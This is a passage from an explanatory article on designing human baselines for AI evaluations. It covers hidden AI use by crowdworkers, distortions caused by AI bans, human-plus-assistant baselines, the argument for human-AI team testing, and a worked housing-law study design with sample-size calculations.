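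Detection is unreliable too. Xu and Malkin mainly looked for people who copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, but they could not confirm who had used AI. None of the Prolific participants admitted to using it, including those they suspected. When they later tested AI agents that operate a web browser, Claude's agent filled in answers without triggering any paste or keyboard events.

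*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use, and 28 of those 44 cited unusually fast completion as a sign of it. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. Although the difference wasn't statistically significant, it suggests that looking for fast workers would miss many AI users.

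Paying for accuracy makes the problem harder because a bonus encourages people to try but also gives them a reason to cheat. In STREAM's example, the specialists work remotely, can earn up to $200 extra, and are banned from using AI, so a supervised room would be safer.

A ban on AI can distort the baseline even if everyone obeys it. METR (2026) reported on an experiment in which 57 software developers did a random selection of their tasks without AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work that way. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the AI-free tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed.

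METR was measuring how much AI speeds developers up, but a contest between people and AI would have the same problem. The missing tasks are probably the ones where developers expect AI to help most, so a contest on the remaining tasks would tend to understate the AI's lead. The effect of the missing developers is harder to predict, because heavy AI users could be better or worse than average when working without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

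#### Allowing it

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can build AI agents for businesses, such as one that checks invoices against contracts. For the human baseline, two people attempted each of seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, a coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those of the same model working alone in the benchmark's own software.

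| Task | Two people, each with the assistant | Their average | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Compliance review | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Banking support | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Airline bookings | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

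Srivastava and colleagues present this as a response to the shortage of non-AI baselines, but it measures a person plus an AI assistant. If a participant had handed the whole task to Claude Code, the model's score would have been recorded as human. The comparison therefore can't show whether AI exceeds people at building agents, and at best shows what a person adds to the model.

Even that is uncertain, because the people and the model used different software. The newer Claude Opus 5, working alone, scored 82% on invoices in Claude Code but 26% in the benchmark's software, on a stricter measure than the one in the table. On slides it scored 44% in Claude Code and 52% in the benchmark's software. The people's lead on invoices and their deficit on slides could therefore both come partly from Claude Code. With only two people per task, one unusually good or bad attempt also makes a large difference.

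People uncovered 83% of the requirements that a simulated business user would reveal only when asked, compared with 65% for the best model. Their AI assistant may have suggested some of the questions, but the result is still useful to a company deciding whether to keep a person in charge of such projects. If a company's engineers already use Claude Code, banning it would give an unrealistically low baseline for a claim about real use.

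### The case against human–AI contests

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that the field should shift its focus from testing whether AI can do a task instead of a person to testing how much more a person can achieve with AI.

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on the idea that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure. If success means that an AI working alone beats a person working alone, developers will tend to build systems that replace people, which could lower wages and increase inequality. They will also have little reason to build systems that ask good questions, admit uncertainty or help their users learn. The gap in finding out what clients want is one example of the weaknesses that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

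The most persuasive evidence they cite is research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who showed that making an AI more accurate when it works alone can make a team of people and AI less effective, because people struggle to predict what a more complex system will do. A contest could therefore rank two systems wrongly for a hospital that wants its doctors to use one. The economic argument is less certain. Benchmarks probably influence developers, but companies would want to automate expensive work even if nobody published a human baseline.

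Kulveit and colleagues propose keeping tests of AI alone, which they say address a different question, as a cheap first check. Tests with simulated human partners would follow, and then, for systems close to release, tests with real people.

Some claims do need a contest between people and AI. McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a system that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher as high risk. Testing researchers who use AI wouldn't show whether the system could do the job without them. Showing that a human–AI team outperforms its members also requires testing the members separately. The first study Kulveit and colleagues suggest would include a human–AI contest, comparing people alone, AI alone and two kinds of team on real software problems.

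### A worked design

Suppose a company claims its AI model can answer tenants' written questions about housing law better than experienced housing advisers can. The claim is about capacity, so both the model and the advisers should work under conditions that let them perform close to their best.

The researchers would draw advisers at random from the staff lists of several advice organisations, choosing people with at least three years' experience. A representative sample of adults would be unsuitable because most adults have never studied housing law. The researchers would report how many advisers refused and why. Those who agreed would work in a supervised room with a legal database and their own notes, but without AI. The model would get the same database. The advisers would earn an hourly wage plus a bonus for accuracy, with no reward for finishing early.

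Twenty advisers in a pilot group would answer practice questions with feedback until their scores levelled off, meaning that their average had risen by less than a point in each of two successive sessions. Every adviser in the main study would then get as many sessions as the pilot group needed. Letting each person stop separately would be less reliable, because one unlucky session can make it look as if someone has stopped improving. Meanwhile, the researchers would use the same practice questions to improve the model's prompt.

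The researchers would also pilot the instructions with both the advisers and the model. If advisers thought they should write to a landlord, or the model kept answering for the wrong country, the researchers would rewrite the instructions and try again. The final wording could differ between advisers and the model, but both versions would have to describe the same task and scoring. Nobody from the pilot would take the main test.

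The main test would combine two time limits with two length limits.

| | Up to 100 words | Up to 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Three questions | Three questions |
| 40 minutes | Three questions | Three questions |

Each adviser would answer 12 questions in random order, taking up to five hours in total over two days. The model would write one set of answers for each length limit, using more computation for as long as it improves them. It would finish within ten minutes either way, so the time limits would affect only the advisers.

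Testing each combination of time and length limits shows which limit holds people back. If the AI led after 10 minutes but not after 40, at both lengths, its advantage would be speed. If it led only when answers could be long, its advantage would come from how it used the extra space. The persuasion study couldn't separate these explanations because it changed both limits at once. The main comparison would use 40 minutes and 400 words, since that gives advisers the best chance to show what they can do.

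Housing lawyers would score every answer from 0 to 100 without knowing who wrote it. They would give marks for each correct and relevant point and deduct them for errors, with larger deductions for advice that could lead to a tenant losing their home. Two lawyers would mark each answer separately, and a third would settle large disagreements. The researchers would also include some answers with added padding, to check that length alone doesn't earn marks.

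#### How many people and questions

Suppose that a lead of 5 points is the smallest that would matter to tenants, and that advisers' scores in the main condition have a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point lead, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The standard values for those two requirements are 0.84 and 1.96, so

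people needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 5² = 7.84 × 225 ÷ 25 ≈ 71

This calculation treats the AI's score as a fixed number, which is reasonable if the researchers average many runs of the model on each question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% on false alarms for new causal claims. Applying that limit here would change 7.84 to about 13.3 and require about 120 people. In STREAM's invented example, 15 experts score 62% on average, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so a baseline of that size couldn't settle a 5-point difference.

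Seventy-one advisers would be enough if the company's claim were only about the questions in the test, but it is about tenants' questions in general, and the AI will do better on some than on others. Adding advisers would measure the AI's lead more precisely on the test questions, but wouldn't show how it performs on the questions the researchers left out. Suppose the AI's lead has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions. With 40 questions, the choice of questions alone would create an uncertainty of about 6 points in either direction, however many advisers took part.

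To have the same 80% chance of detecting a 5-point lead, the researchers must keep the combined variation from people and questions within the limit that 71 people would have used up by themselves:

225 ÷ people + 400 ÷ questions = 25 ÷ 7.84

A study with equal numbers of advisers and questions needs 7.84 × 625 ÷ 25 = 196 of each. Every adviser would still answer only 12 questions, and each question would get answers from 12 advisers, three in each condition. The 15-point figure should come from a pilot in which each adviser answers three questions per condition, because scores based on so few questions vary more. Some of that extra variation comes from the questions, so the formula counts it twice and tends to give a slightly larger study than necessary.

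The test would take up to 980 hours of advisers' time, plus practice. Researchers who can't get that many hours could use 71 advisers and limit the claim to the questions they tested.

#### A result that would defeat the claim

STREAM asks evaluators to state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered it before testing. In this study, the 95% interval would extend about 3.5 points either side of the AI's measured lead. The researchers would announce in advance how they would interpret the lead in the main condition:

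- Above 3.5 points, the whole interval is above zero and the result supports the claim.
- Below 1.5 points, the interval rules out a lead of 5 points and the claim fails.
- Anything in between leaves the question open.

If the AI and the advisers were equally good, the study would have about an 80% chance of defeating the claim. If the claim failed, the company could still report a 12-point lead in the ten-minute conditions, but only as a result about advisers who have ten minutes to answer, not as support for the original claim.
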